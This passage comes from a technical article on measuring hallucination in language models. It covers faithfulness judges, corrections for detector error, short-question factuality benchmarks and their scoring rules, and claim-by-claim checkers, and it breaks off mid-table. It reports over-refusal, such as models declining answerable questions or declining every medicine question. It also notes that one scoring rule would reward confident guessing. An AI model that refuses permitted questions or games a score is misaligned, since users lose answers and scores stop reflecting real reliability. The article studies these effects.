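FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's leaderboard, which used HHEM. When all three kinds of hallucination counted, FaithJudge reversed six of the 45 pairs of models relative to the human labels, while the leaderboard reversed 16. A random ranking would reverse about 22 on average. The leaderboard covers many more articles than FaithBench, so some of its reversals may reflect the different material.

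An unsupported statement can differ from its source by a single word. A news report called the chemical paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic", and Grok-3's summary called it "carcinogenic". FaithJudge flagged the change in certainty, which is correct under a faithfulness standard. Tamber and colleagues called it a "critical factual error" and added that, to their understanding, there is too little evidence that the chemical causes cancer. Their point about evidence concerns factual accuracy rather than faithfulness, because the summary would be just as unsupported by the news report if later research proved the chemical carcinogenic.

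FaithJudge's main limitation is that people must label several summaries of an article before it can assess a new summary of that article. The method suits a fixed benchmark that tests new models on old articles, and a firm could use it by labelling summaries of a few dozen of its own reports. Another limitation is that FaithJudge's existing labelled summaries come from older models, so they may be less helpful if newer models make different kinds of mistakes.

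Newer models have also improved without such examples. Si and colleagues compared detectors on twelve sets of human-labelled claims and reported average scores of 76.1 for GPT-4o and 83.0 for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84.4 with reasoning and 76.8 without. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter detector, FaithLens, to explain its verdicts, rewarding explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict. They report that FaithLens beat GPT-5.2 on average. Older detector results may therefore understate what a benchmark can achieve now, but these averages can't be compared directly with FaithJudge's 84.0% because FaithBench is not one of the twelve sets.

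### When the judge knows that an addition is true

An LLM judge's knowledge of the world can influence a verdict that should depend only on the document. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,336 news summaries, divided about equally into three groups. Summaries in the first group contained only supported statements. Those in the second had an added true description of a person, place or organisation, such as "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast", and those in the third had a false description, such as "a city in America". The judge had to identify which group each summary belonged to.

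GPT-4o did only moderately well, with an average F1 of 0.46 over the three groups, compared with 0.32 for random answers. (F1 combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Telling GPT-4o to think step by step hardly changed the overall score but led it to label more of the true additions as free of hallucination.

To see why, Qi and colleagues examined 30 errors from the step-by-step version. In 19 of them (63.3%), GPT-4o had answered "no hallucination" because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the document contained the added fact. In nine, it called an addition false because it lacked evidence, and the other two were reasoning errors. Retrieving passages from the document and from a knowledge base corrected up to 11 of the 19. Larger models did not reliably do better.

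The study is limited as evidence about ordinary faithfulness scores because it had only thirty errors, and a program inserted all the additions, which were short descriptions. The prompt also asked about both truth and support, which could encourage a judge to use outside knowledge. But there are signs of the same bias when the question is only about support. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 FaithBench summaries whose worst hallucination was benign, but only 74 of the 396 with an unwanted one. The models that Ding and colleagues prompted also tended to accept sentences that depended on outside knowledge.

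How often a judge accepts true additions will depend on the subject. If a summary adds the correct location of Toyota's head office, the judge may accept it because the fact was probably in its training data. The judge is more likely to flag an added statement that Halden's head office is in Hull, since it has only the report to go on and the report doesn't mention this. Measured rates of unsupported statements in summaries of well-known news stories may therefore be lower than the strict rule would give, and they would be a poor guide to rates for private documents.

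A designer can test a judge by giving it a few dozen summaries with known additions, half of them true and half false. If the judge flags the false additions much more often than the true ones, its own knowledge is affecting the score.

### How reliable detectors are on long documents

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a test set for measuring detectors on longer material. It contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions about supplied texts, which average 9,300 characters, with the longest at 94,000. Annotators labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as hallucinated if any sentence contradicted the text or lacked support in it. The share of hallucinated answers, 35%, is probably higher than in normal use, because Chen and colleagues picked questions on which one model's answer shared few words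 with the stored answer.

The best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, had an F1 of 0.694. It found 82% of the hallucinated answers, but only 60% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Together with its accuracy of 74.9%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the faithful answers. A benchmark that used this detector would have reported a hallucination rate of about 47%, compared with 35% based on the human labels.

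All the detectors did worse on texts of more than 5,000 characters. Claude's F1 was 0.712 on texts under 1,000 characters and 0.621 on the long ones, and a model fine-tuned for the task fell from 0.725 to 0.504. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are in each group, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop supports the suspicion that some of the higher hallucination rates on Vectara's new leaderboard, which uses longer articles, come from detector errors.

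Chen and colleagues also found that a detector can look much better than it is when it is tested on artificial errors or against labels from a language model. The fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written wrong answers on request, but only 0.663 on the naturally occurring errors in TRIVIA+. With three examples in its prompt, the Claude judge scored 0.929 against an LLM judge's labels and 0.692 against the human labels. The LLM's labels were right only 74.9% of the time, so the higher score mostly shows that two similar judges make similar mistakes.

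Human labels also contain errors. After two rounds of training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for a sentence and removed some of the weaker annotators. A designer who tests a detector against one hurried annotator's labels may count the annotator's mistakes as the detector's.

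### Correcting a rate for detector errors

A designer who knows a detector's *sensitivity* and *specificity* can estimate the true hallucination rate from the measured one. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of faithful summaries that it passes.

Let *r* be the true rate and *m* the measured rate. The detector correctly flags *r* × sensitivity of all summaries. It also wrongly flags (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity) of them. The measured rate is the sum:

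*m* = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in *r* gives *m* = *r* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity), and solving for *r* gives the correction:

*r* = (*m* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, since otherwise the detector is no better than guessing. The next table shows what a hypothetical detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report.

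| True rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 4% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| 40% | 32% | 3% | 35% |

This detector overstates low hallucination rates and understates high ones. The measured rate for a model with a true rate of 10% is only 1.4 times that of a model with a true rate of 5%. At a true rate of 5%, more than half of the summaries it flags are faithful.

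Small gaps between good models may then mean little. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 5%, but one writes in a style that causes slightly more false alarms, so the detector's specificity is 94% for that model and 95% for the other. Their measured rates will be 9.7% and 8.75%. This gap of almost one percentage point comes entirely from the detector, and testing more articles won't remove it. Much smaller differences in specificity could have changed the order of the best models on Vectara's August 2025 table.

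The correction also increases sampling error. With 1,000 summaries and a measured rate of 8.75%, the 95% margin is about 1.75 points either way. The correction divides by 0.75, which widens the margin to about 2.3 points. This does not include uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity.

The detector's two error rates must be measured on the same kind of material as the benchmark. On FaithBench, FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of the consistent summaries. On Tamber and colleagues' leaderboard, which also includes tasks from RAGTruth, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a measured hallucination rate of 6.26%. Correcting that figure with the FaithBench error rates gives an impossible true rate of about −10%. The FaithBench summaries are harder to judge, so error rates measured on them don't apply to the whole leaderboard.

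The grader's sensitivity and specificity must also be the same for every model in the comparison, and the results of Valjakka and colleagues show that they may not be. GPT-5-mini graded 300 answers from each of three chatbots for factual correctness, under instructions that separated missing details from contradicted ones. We can calculate its sensitivity and specificity for each chatbot from the reported error counts. The last column shows the result of the correction using the overall sensitivity (83.5%) and specificity (88.4%) across all 900 answers.

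| Chatbot | Rate by human labels | Measured rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 34.7% | 81.6% | 94.1% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 42.7% | 84.3% | 91.0% | 43.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 53.7% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-5-mini gave many more false alarms on Mistral's answers than on Gemma's. The two chatbots were 13 points apart according to the human labels, but the measured gap was 19 points, and the correction increased it to over 26. Here, the uncorrected rates were closer to the truth for both chatbots.

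Faithfulness tests can have the same problem when one model adds more true but unsupported statements than another. Suppose two models each make unsupported statements in 10% of their summaries. The first model's are all false, but the second model's are true in half of those summaries. If a judge catches 80% of the summaries with false additions and 40% of those with true ones, roughly as FaithJudge did on FaithBench, its sensitivity is 80% for the first model and 60% for the second. With a specificity of 95%, it flags 12.5% of the first model's summaries and 10.5% of the second's. Correcting both rates with the first model's sensitivity and specificity gives 10% and 7.3%, so the second model looks more faithful only because some of its additions are true.

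A designer could avoid this by estimating the detector's errors separately for each model, but that takes a lot of labelling. With 100 faithful summaries from a model, an estimated specificity of 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is nearly as large as many hallucination rates on leaderboards.

Reviewers can often save work by checking every summary that the detector flags and only a random sample of those it passes. For example, suppose a detector flags 88 of 1,000 summaries and reviewers confirm that 40 of them contain hallucinations. If they then check 200 of the 912 that passed and find two more hallucinations, that suggests about nine among all 912. The estimated rate is therefore 49 in 1,000, or 4.9%. This method takes 288 human labels and removes the false alarms, but two errors in 200 are too few to estimate the misses precisely, so the results are consistent with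 a rate anywhere from about 4% to 7%.

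## Testing factual knowledge with short questions

In a closed-book test, the model answers each question with a name, a date or a number, and the grader compares its response with a stored answer. The grader does not have to search a long document for support, so automatic grading is much easier than for summaries. The remaining difficulties are bad questions, wrong stored answers and deciding how to score "I don't know". A different scoring rule for "I don't know" can move a model from the bottom of a ranking to the top, even if all the responses stay the same.

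### Writing questions with one stable answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA, published in 2024, set the pattern for many later tests. People wrote its 4,326 short questions, each of which had to have a single answer that would not change over time. A second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed.

Writing questions by hand is slow, so newer benchmarks often use a language model to write them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a 6,000-question test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the bad ones. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences;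 and science, engineering and mathematics.

One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, but many cases have. The revised version asks for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. Another draft asked what error appeared in "the example" of a piece of JavaScript, which only someone looking at the source page could answer, so the program rewrote the question to describe the code. The program also deleted a question about the exact date on which the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a fact about one web page and of no use to a programmer.

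Some ambiguity is harder to notice. Bang and colleagues give "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" as a sample question from HalluLens. President Truman relieved MacArthur of his command, but General Ridgway also relieved him, in the sense of taking over his post. If the benchmark stores only one of these names as the answer, a model that gives the other will probably be marked wrong.

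Including a date in a question can keep its answer from changing. The stored answer to "Who is the company's chief executive?" has to be updated with every new appointment, but the answer to "Who was its chief executive on 1 January 2020?" stays the same. Questions about software can specify a version number for the same reason.

Jackson and colleagues also removed easy questions. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested the candidate questions on models from several companies to check that the final set was hard enough. This keeps the best models from all scoring close to 100%, but it means that the error rates measure performance on unusually hard questions. A model that gets 40% of them wrong will do far better on the questions most people ask.

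Using GPT-5 to write, filter and revise the questions could also favour related models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit the GPT-5 family, and suggest using several companies' models in a later version.

### Storing the answer and grading the response

In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of 1,000 questions, after finding faults in SimpleQA. They corrected or removed questions whose sources disagreed or whose stored answers were wrong, since a wrong stored answer penalises models that answer correctly. They also removed near-duplicates, which can give a model credit for the same fact several times. Some topics had far too many questions, which made the overall score mostly a measure of knowledge of those topics, so the researchers rebalanced them. They also rewrote parts of the grader's instructions.

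Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort the scores of accurate models most. When Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the automatically generated answers in HalluLens, 97.2% were correct. If the other 2.8% of the key is wrong regardless of what the model knows, a model that answers every question and gets 95% of the facts right will get credit for only about 92.3% (95% × 0.972). Its measured error rate will be 7.7% instead of 5%. For a model that gets half the facts right, the same errors in the key raise the error rate only from 50% to 51.4%.

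SimpleQA has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. AA-Omniscience adds a fourth, partially correct, for a response that is accurate but at the wrong level of detail. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "25" is graded partially correct, "28.0" is graded incorrect, and a response saying that the model isn't certain without a reliable source is graded not attempted.

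An LLM judge assigns these grades, which involves many small decisions. Under the judge's instructions for AA-Omniscience, a response in which the model says it doesn't know but mentions two possible names counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right. "1.5" is incorrect when the stored software version is "1.5.0". Numbers should match to the last significant figure of the stored answer, yet one worked example accepts 1.75 for a person's height in metres when the stored answer is 1.73. That example is meant to show that the unit can be left out, but a grader could easily conclude from it that near misses are acceptable.

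Jackson and colleagues chose their first grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it agreed with human grading more closely than the three alternatives they tried. For HalluLens, Bang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which judged correctness accurately in 95.6% of the cases they checked and abstention in 96.7%.

The prompt affects how often a model abstains. AA-Omniscience asks for only the answer and tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. Without that instruction, a model trained to be helpful might reasonably offer its best guess. A benchmark that counts wrong guesses as hallucinations should therefore publish its prompt along with its scores.

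### Leaked and outdated answers

Public questions, like public articles, can leak into training data, so Artificial Analysis keeps most of its benchmark's questions private. The launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), announced the release of 600 questions (10%), chosen to match the topics and typical scores of the full set. Developers can use these to see what the test is like and estimate a model's overall result, but there are too few to compare models on a single topic.

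A public portion can also help detect leaks, because a model trained on the published questions should do better on them than on the private ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones when that version came out. This is a useful baseline but weak evidence about leaks, since the models had been trained before the new public questions appeared. If later models scored higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that would be stronger evidence of a leak.

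HalluLens has a language model write 5,000 new questions for each evaluation. Across three runs, the scores varied by about one percentage point on average. But two laboratories testing different models will usually use different questions, so a gap of about a point between their results may come from the questions.

Writing new questions doesn't help when a model is asked about events after its training data ends, such as the Paris Games in the Olympics example. Jackson and colleagues estimated when the answer to each question first became public. They prefer recent facts and consider it fair that older models lose some points as a result, but under 2% of the questions were first answerable in 2025. Conversely, the answer key can become outdated, so a question about a tax threshold needs either a date in its wording or someone to update the answer.

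### Known facts and invented things

HalluLens has two tasks that treat abstention in opposite ways. The first, PreciseWikiQA, asks about facts on Wikipedia pages, which stand in for the model's training data. Since the answer was supposedly available to the model, HalluLens calls an abstention a *false refusal* and counts it as a fault.

The questions come from 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality. Bang and colleagues sort the pages into ten groups by how central each page is in the network of links between them, which they use as a rough guide to how often the page's subject appears in training data. They take 500 pages from each group and pick a section of each page at random. A language model writes a question about the section and then, in a separate step, answers it from the text. The program tries again if the text doesn't contain the answer, and discards questions whose answers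 are longer than ten words.

A small model can be trained on all of Wikipedia and still retain little about minor subjects. If it hasn't retained a film's rank in a critics' poll and responds that it doesn't know, that response is accurate, but PreciseWikiQA still records a false refusal. The false refusal rate therefore reflects both how much a model has retained and how often it is excessively cautious, refusing questions it could have answered.

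The second task, NonExistentRefusal, asks about things that don't exist, so the model should decline or say that it knows of no such thing. One set of 8,000 questions uses invented names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, made by recombining parts of real names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". The other set has 1,950 questions about fictional businesses, events and products. Two language models proposed names for these and a third combined them, because models often recognise names they invented. The researchers then removed any name that a web search could find.

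The checks on the first set are weaker. Bang and colleagues looked up the species names in only one database, which has some 145,000 records, far fewer than the number of known species. A recombined name might occasionally belong to a real species missing from the database, and a model that described it correctly would then be marked as hallucinating.

The score is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of questions on which the response treats the invented thing as real. GPT-4o did this for 65.9% of the recombined names and 18.7% of the businesses, events and products, probably because a plausible Latin name is harder to recognise as false. A hedged response still counts as a false acceptance if it treats the thing as real. For example, a Claude model described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently say. The Gemma models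 had low rates on medicines, but they declined to give information about any medicine, real or invented, so these rates don't show that they could tell the difference.

The two tasks are more informative together, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the second and fail the first completely. The table shows how often four of the models refused real questions, how often they avoided treating an invented thing as real (averaged over the two sets), and the difference between those rates.

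| Model | Refused a real question | Did not accept an invented thing | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 57.7% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 93.1% | 36 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 13.6% | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 86.8% | 4 |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted far fewer invented subjects than GPT-4o, but it refused questions about real subjects almost as often as questions about invented ones. GPT-4o's behaviour depended much more on whether the subject was real. The difference between a model's two refusal rates is only a rough measure of its ability to tell real subjects from invented ones, because the questions about real subjects ask for one precise fact, while those about invented subjects invite a general description. A cleaner test would use the same kind of question for both, for instance by asking for descriptions.

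### Three denominators for one set of answers

Benchmarks that classify the same responses as wrong can still report very different hallucination rates, because they divide the number of wrong responses by different totals. Let *c* be the number of correct responses, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. Three totals are common.

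| Rate | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over all questions | *i* / (*c* + *i* + *p* + *a*) | How often a user who asks a question gets a wrong answer |
| Over attempted questions (HalluLens) | *i* / (*c* + *i* + *p*) | How often an answer is wrong when the model gives one |
| Over questions not answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | *i* / (*i* + *p* + *a*) | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

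HalluLens has no partial grade, so *p* is zero there. It also counts an answer as incorrect if the grader can't verify it, on the grounds that every question has a known answer.

For models from 2024, Bang and colleagues published the share of questions each model refused and the share of its attempted answers that were wrong. These two figures are enough to calculate all three rates. The steps for Llama-3.1-405B, per 100 questions, are as follows.

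1. It refused 56.77 questions, so it attempted 100 − 56.77 = 43.23.
2. Of those attempts, 26.84% were wrong, which is 43.23 × 0.2684 = 11.60 wrong answers.
3. The questions it did not answer correctly are the refusals plus the wrong answers, 56.77 + 11.60 = 68.37.
4. The AA-Omniscience rate is therefore 11.60 / 68.37 = 17.0%.

The model must have answered the remaining 31.63 questions correctly, which matches the published figure of 31.62% apart from rounding. The same steps give these results for the other two models.

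| Per 100 questions | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 56.77 | 4.13 | 83.09 |
| Attempted | 43.23 | 95.87 | 16.91 |
| Wrong | 11.60 | 43.29 | 8.18 |
| Not answered correctly | 68.37 | 47.42 | 91.27 |
| **Wrong, over all questions** | 11.6% | 43.3% | 8.2% |
| **Wrong, over attempted questions** | 26.8% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| **Wrong, over questions not answered correctly** | 17.0% | 91.3% | 9.0% |

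Llama-3.1-8B has the highest rate of the three models over attempted questions and the lowest over questions not answered correctly. When it gives an answer, it is wrong nearly half the time. But it refused 83 of the 91 questions it didn't get right, and the AA-Omniscience formula counts refusals in the denominator but not the numerator.

GPT-4o's rate doubles for the opposite reason. It answered almost every question, so only 4 of its 47 failures were refusals and the rest were wrong answers. Its 52.6 correct answers lower its HalluLens rate, where they make up more than half of the denominator, but the AA-Omniscience formula leaves them out.

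These converted figures show only the effect of the formula on one fixed set of responses. They are not the scores the three models would get on AA-Omniscience, which has harder questions and encourages models to abstain.

On NonExistentRefusal, no response can be correct, so dividing by all questions or by questions not answered correctly gives the same result, the false acceptance rate. Dividing by attempted questions would be pointless, because every attempt is wrong and any model that made one would score 100%.

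### What the AA-Omniscience rate isolates

A model can lower its rate of wrong answers over all questions by learning more facts, even if it still guesses whenever it doesn't know. The third denominator removes much of this effect by leaving out the questions the model answered correctly. The earlier argument for recording gaps in knowledge and invented answers separately is similar.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting show why the hallucination rate is useful. Both had an accuracy of 39% in the original results from Jackson and colleagues, so they would have tied on a test that reported only accuracy. But Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Out of every 100 questions, each model failed to answer 61 correctly. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39 of those, and GPT-5 to about 49.

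The difference matters most when a model can pass a question on, for example to a search tool. A model that recognises the limits of its knowledge can look up what it doesn't know, whereas one that guesses may never call the tool. Jackson and colleagues recommend models with low hallucination rates for this kind of work, even those with poor accuracy. One of their examples is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%.

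The main objection is that a knowledgeable model can have a high hallucination rate while making few errors. In September 2026, *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the original question set, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort setting with an accuracy of 67% and an overall score of 43. The overall score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 24% of Fable's answers were wrong. That is roughly 73% of the 33% of questions it didn't get right, and this 73% is its hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku has a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its figures imply that about 22% of its answers were wrong, nearly the same share as Fable's. A different grader marked Haiku's answers, so the small difference between those shares means nothing. On the same questions, Fable would give four times as many correct answers as Haiku.

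The same page ranks MiniCPM5-1B first, with a hallucination rate of 1%. The name suggests a model of about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it almost certainly achieved the low rate by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer. This may suit a component that hands hard questions to something else, but a person who wanted answers would find the model useless.

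The rate also doesn't measure the chance that an answer is wrong. If partial answers are ignored, the published figures imply that about 58% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate because it attempted fewer questions. In the HalluLens results, GPT-4o's converted rate of 91.3% is worse than Qwen2.5-7B's 84.1%, although GPT-4o got 43 of every 100 questions wrong and Qwen got 73.

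The rate may not isolate behaviour, because each model's rate is calculated from a different set of questions, the ones it failed. For a weak model, these include many subjects absent from its training data, where its lack of knowledge should be easy to detect. A strong model's failures are more likely to be near misses, such as the right court case with the wrong year, where high confidence may have been reasonable. Two models that are equally good at estimating whether their answers are correct could therefore have different rates.

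Lucky guesses also distort the rate. If a model doesn't know the answers to 50 questions, abstains on 20 and guesses on 30, it guesses 60% of the time. But if six of those guesses are right, they count as correct and drop out of the calculation, which leaves 24 wrong answers out of 44 failures, or 54.5%. The effect is small when the answers are names or dates, which are hard to guess, and larger when only a few answers are plausible.

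None of the three rates is enough for someone choosing a model. If a benchmark's designers publish the counts of correct, incorrect, partially correct and abstaining responses, readers can calculate whichever rate suits their purpose.

### Combining knowledge and errors in one score

AA-Omniscience also has a single headline score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the Net Score. A correct answer earns one point, an incorrect answer loses one, and partial answers and abstentions earn nothing. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100:

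index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it answers nothing. Only three of the 36 models in the original results scored above zero, so a model that answered nothing would have placed fourth. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%.

The penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If the model has a probability *q* of being right and a wrong answer loses *k* points, the expected gain from answering is *q* − *k*(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With the penalty of one point, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. With no penalty, as in a test that reports only accuracy, it should always guess. The prompt includes an instruction to prefer admitting ignorance to being wrong, but it does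 not mention the 50% threshold. A model could reasonably follow that instruction by answering only when it was 80% sure, and it would lose points by skipping questions it was between 50% and 80% sure about.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower the threshold to one in three. In the HalluLens results, this change would reverse the ranking of two models. With a one-point penalty, Llama-3.1-405B would score 20.0 and GPT-4o 9.3, but with a half-point penalty, GPT-4o would lead by 30.9 to 25.8. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.66. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one, and that varies by application.

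SimpleQA's headline score gives less weight to errors. It is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. On the HalluLens data, it would be 53.7% for GPT-4o, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-405B and 14.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The score equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts. An extra guess therefore raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For GPT-4o that threshold is 27%, so training a model to maximise this score would teach it to give answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

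### How a new grader and new questions changed AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis has changed the benchmark several times since launching it in November 2025, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In the first half of 2026, the company replaced the original grader with Gemini 3 Flash Preview because Google was withdrawing the older model. It switched the grader to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August and introduced a new question set, v1.1, in October.

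Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the change on 6 August and reported that most models' scores on its Intelligence Index moved by less than a point, with a slight overall increase and a largest rise of 2.7 points. The index averages many benchmarks, and the same update also changed the graders of two other tests and the version of a fourth. The announcement does not report the effect on AA-Omniscience separately.

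At the time, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 8% of the Intelligence Index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) made up another 4%. If the new grader had raised both by five points for a model, its Intelligence Index would have risen by 0.6 points. The company applied the new grader to all its published results, so scores on the current page are comparable with each other, but a score copied from the site in July may not be comparable with one copied in September.

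The October change was bigger. The v1.1 set has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis dropped the 600 questions it had made public and the saturated ones, which most models answer correctly and so no longer distinguish between models. It also added some new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Most models scored lower on v1.1, which the company attributes to the removal of the saturated questions.

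An invented model shows why. It starts with 100 questions, and the designer then removes 30 that it answers correctly.

| | 100 questions | 70 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, abstained | 60, 20, 20 | 30, 20, 20 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 42.9% |
| Net Score | 40 | 14.3 |
| Wrong, over attempted questions | 25% | 40% |
| Wrong, over questions not answered correctly | 50% | 50% |

Removing questions that a model gets right makes the model look worse on every measure except the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, which leaves correct answers out of its denominator. This is an advantage, because a designer can make a test harder this way without changing the rate. The new and corrected questions in the update could still have changed the rate.

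Not every model scored lower on v1.1. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had a Net Score of 43 on the original set and 46 on v1.1, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 68%. GPT-5.6 Luna graded the answers on both sets, so a change of grader doesn't explain the rise. By the same subtraction as before, Claude Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers fell from about 24% to 22%, and its hallucination rate fell from about 73% to 69%. Correcting faulty questions may have helped, since a model that knows a lot loses the most from a wrong answer key.

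Chance could also explain it. The standard error of the Net Score, as a fraction of 100 points, is √((*C* + *I* − (*C* − *I*)²)/*n*), where *C* and *I* are the shares of correct and incorrect answers and *n* is the number of questions. For this model, the 95% margin is about ±2 points with 6,000 questions and ±3 points with 3,000. Halving the question set made the test harder to saturate but also made small differences between models less certain.

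## Checking long answers and cited sources

A benchmark can't store a single correct answer to a request such as "Tell me about Halden Pumps", because a model might reply with four claims or forty, some right and some wrong. Benchmarks for long answers therefore split each answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, and report the share that the evidence supports. Two systems established this method: FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which checks biographies against Wikipedia, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei et al., 2024), which uses Google Search.

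### From an answer to a score

Suppose a model writes, "Halden Pumps, a much-admired manufacturer based in Hull, opened its second factory in May 2025 and employs 500 people." A typical checker checks this sentence in five steps.

1. It splits the sentence into claims that make sense on their own: Halden is much admired, Halden is based in Hull, Halden opened its second factory in May 2025, and Halden employs 500 people.
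2. It drops the first claim, which is an opinion.
3. It searches for evidence on each of the other three.
4. An entailment model or an LLM judge decides whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. It combines the verdicts. If the evidence supports everything except the staff number, two claims out of three pass, so the hallucination rate per claim is 33%.

The result depends on how finely the checker splits the sentence. If it counted the second factory's existence and opening date as separate claims, three of the four claims would be supported, and the rate of unsupported claims would be 25%. Claim-based rates are therefore comparable only if the same method was used to split the text into claims.

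Splitting a sentence into claims can also lose information. Bang and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the flag of Japan's Empress has a similar chrysanthemum design, but smaller, on a white background and in a square shape. They split it into three claims, about the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape. None includes the smaller size, so a mistake about it would go unchecked.

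The second step should drop only claims that nobody could verify, such as that a company is much admired. Some claims could be verified, but the search finds nothing on them. If the checker drops those too, it will miss many invented details, because there is usually no evidence about things that never happened.

### How evidence produces wrong verdicts

Once a checker has retrieved its evidence, it checks whether the text supports the statement, as a faithfulness test does. The main difference is that the text comes from a search instead of the user. If the search returns the Halden report, the checker will accept March as the factory's opening date and reject May, even though the benchmark is supposed to measure truth.

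*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects SAFE. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query based on what it has found so far. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. But the search service returns only short snippets of each web page. If the evidence for a true claim is in a table or footnote that no snippet includes, SAFE marks the claim as unsupported. A vaguely worded snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim.

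Fan and colleagues built a judge that can open the pages. It runs up to five searches per claim, but stops earlier if a language model rates the evidence as sufficient. In each round, it can fetch the text of about two web pages and one PDF. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to roughly 1,500 words, and compares the claim with them. If the result is still inconclusive, it passes the claim to a language model that does its own web searches.

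To test this judge, two postgraduates extracted and labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took about ten hours. They checked whether each cited source was correct and whether it supported the claim. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and how often each automatic judge agreed with their final labels.

| Comparison | Is the source correct? | Does it support the claim? |
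|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the annotators | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the annotators | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge with the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |

Reading full texts probably helps, but the sample is small. The new judge's three-point lead over the OpenAI model on support amounts to about four claims, which could be chance. Its cost, about a third of the OpenAI model's, is a stronger argument for it. The new judge still disagreed with the annotators on roughly one claim in eight, so small differences between models on this benchmark mean little.

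### Choosing where to look for evidence

The same claim can pass or fail depending on which source the checker uses. Suppose Halden has no Wikipedia page, its website has the report with the misprinted date, and a Leeds newspaper covered the opening in May.

| Evidence | "The factory opened in March" (false) | "The factory opened in May" (true) |
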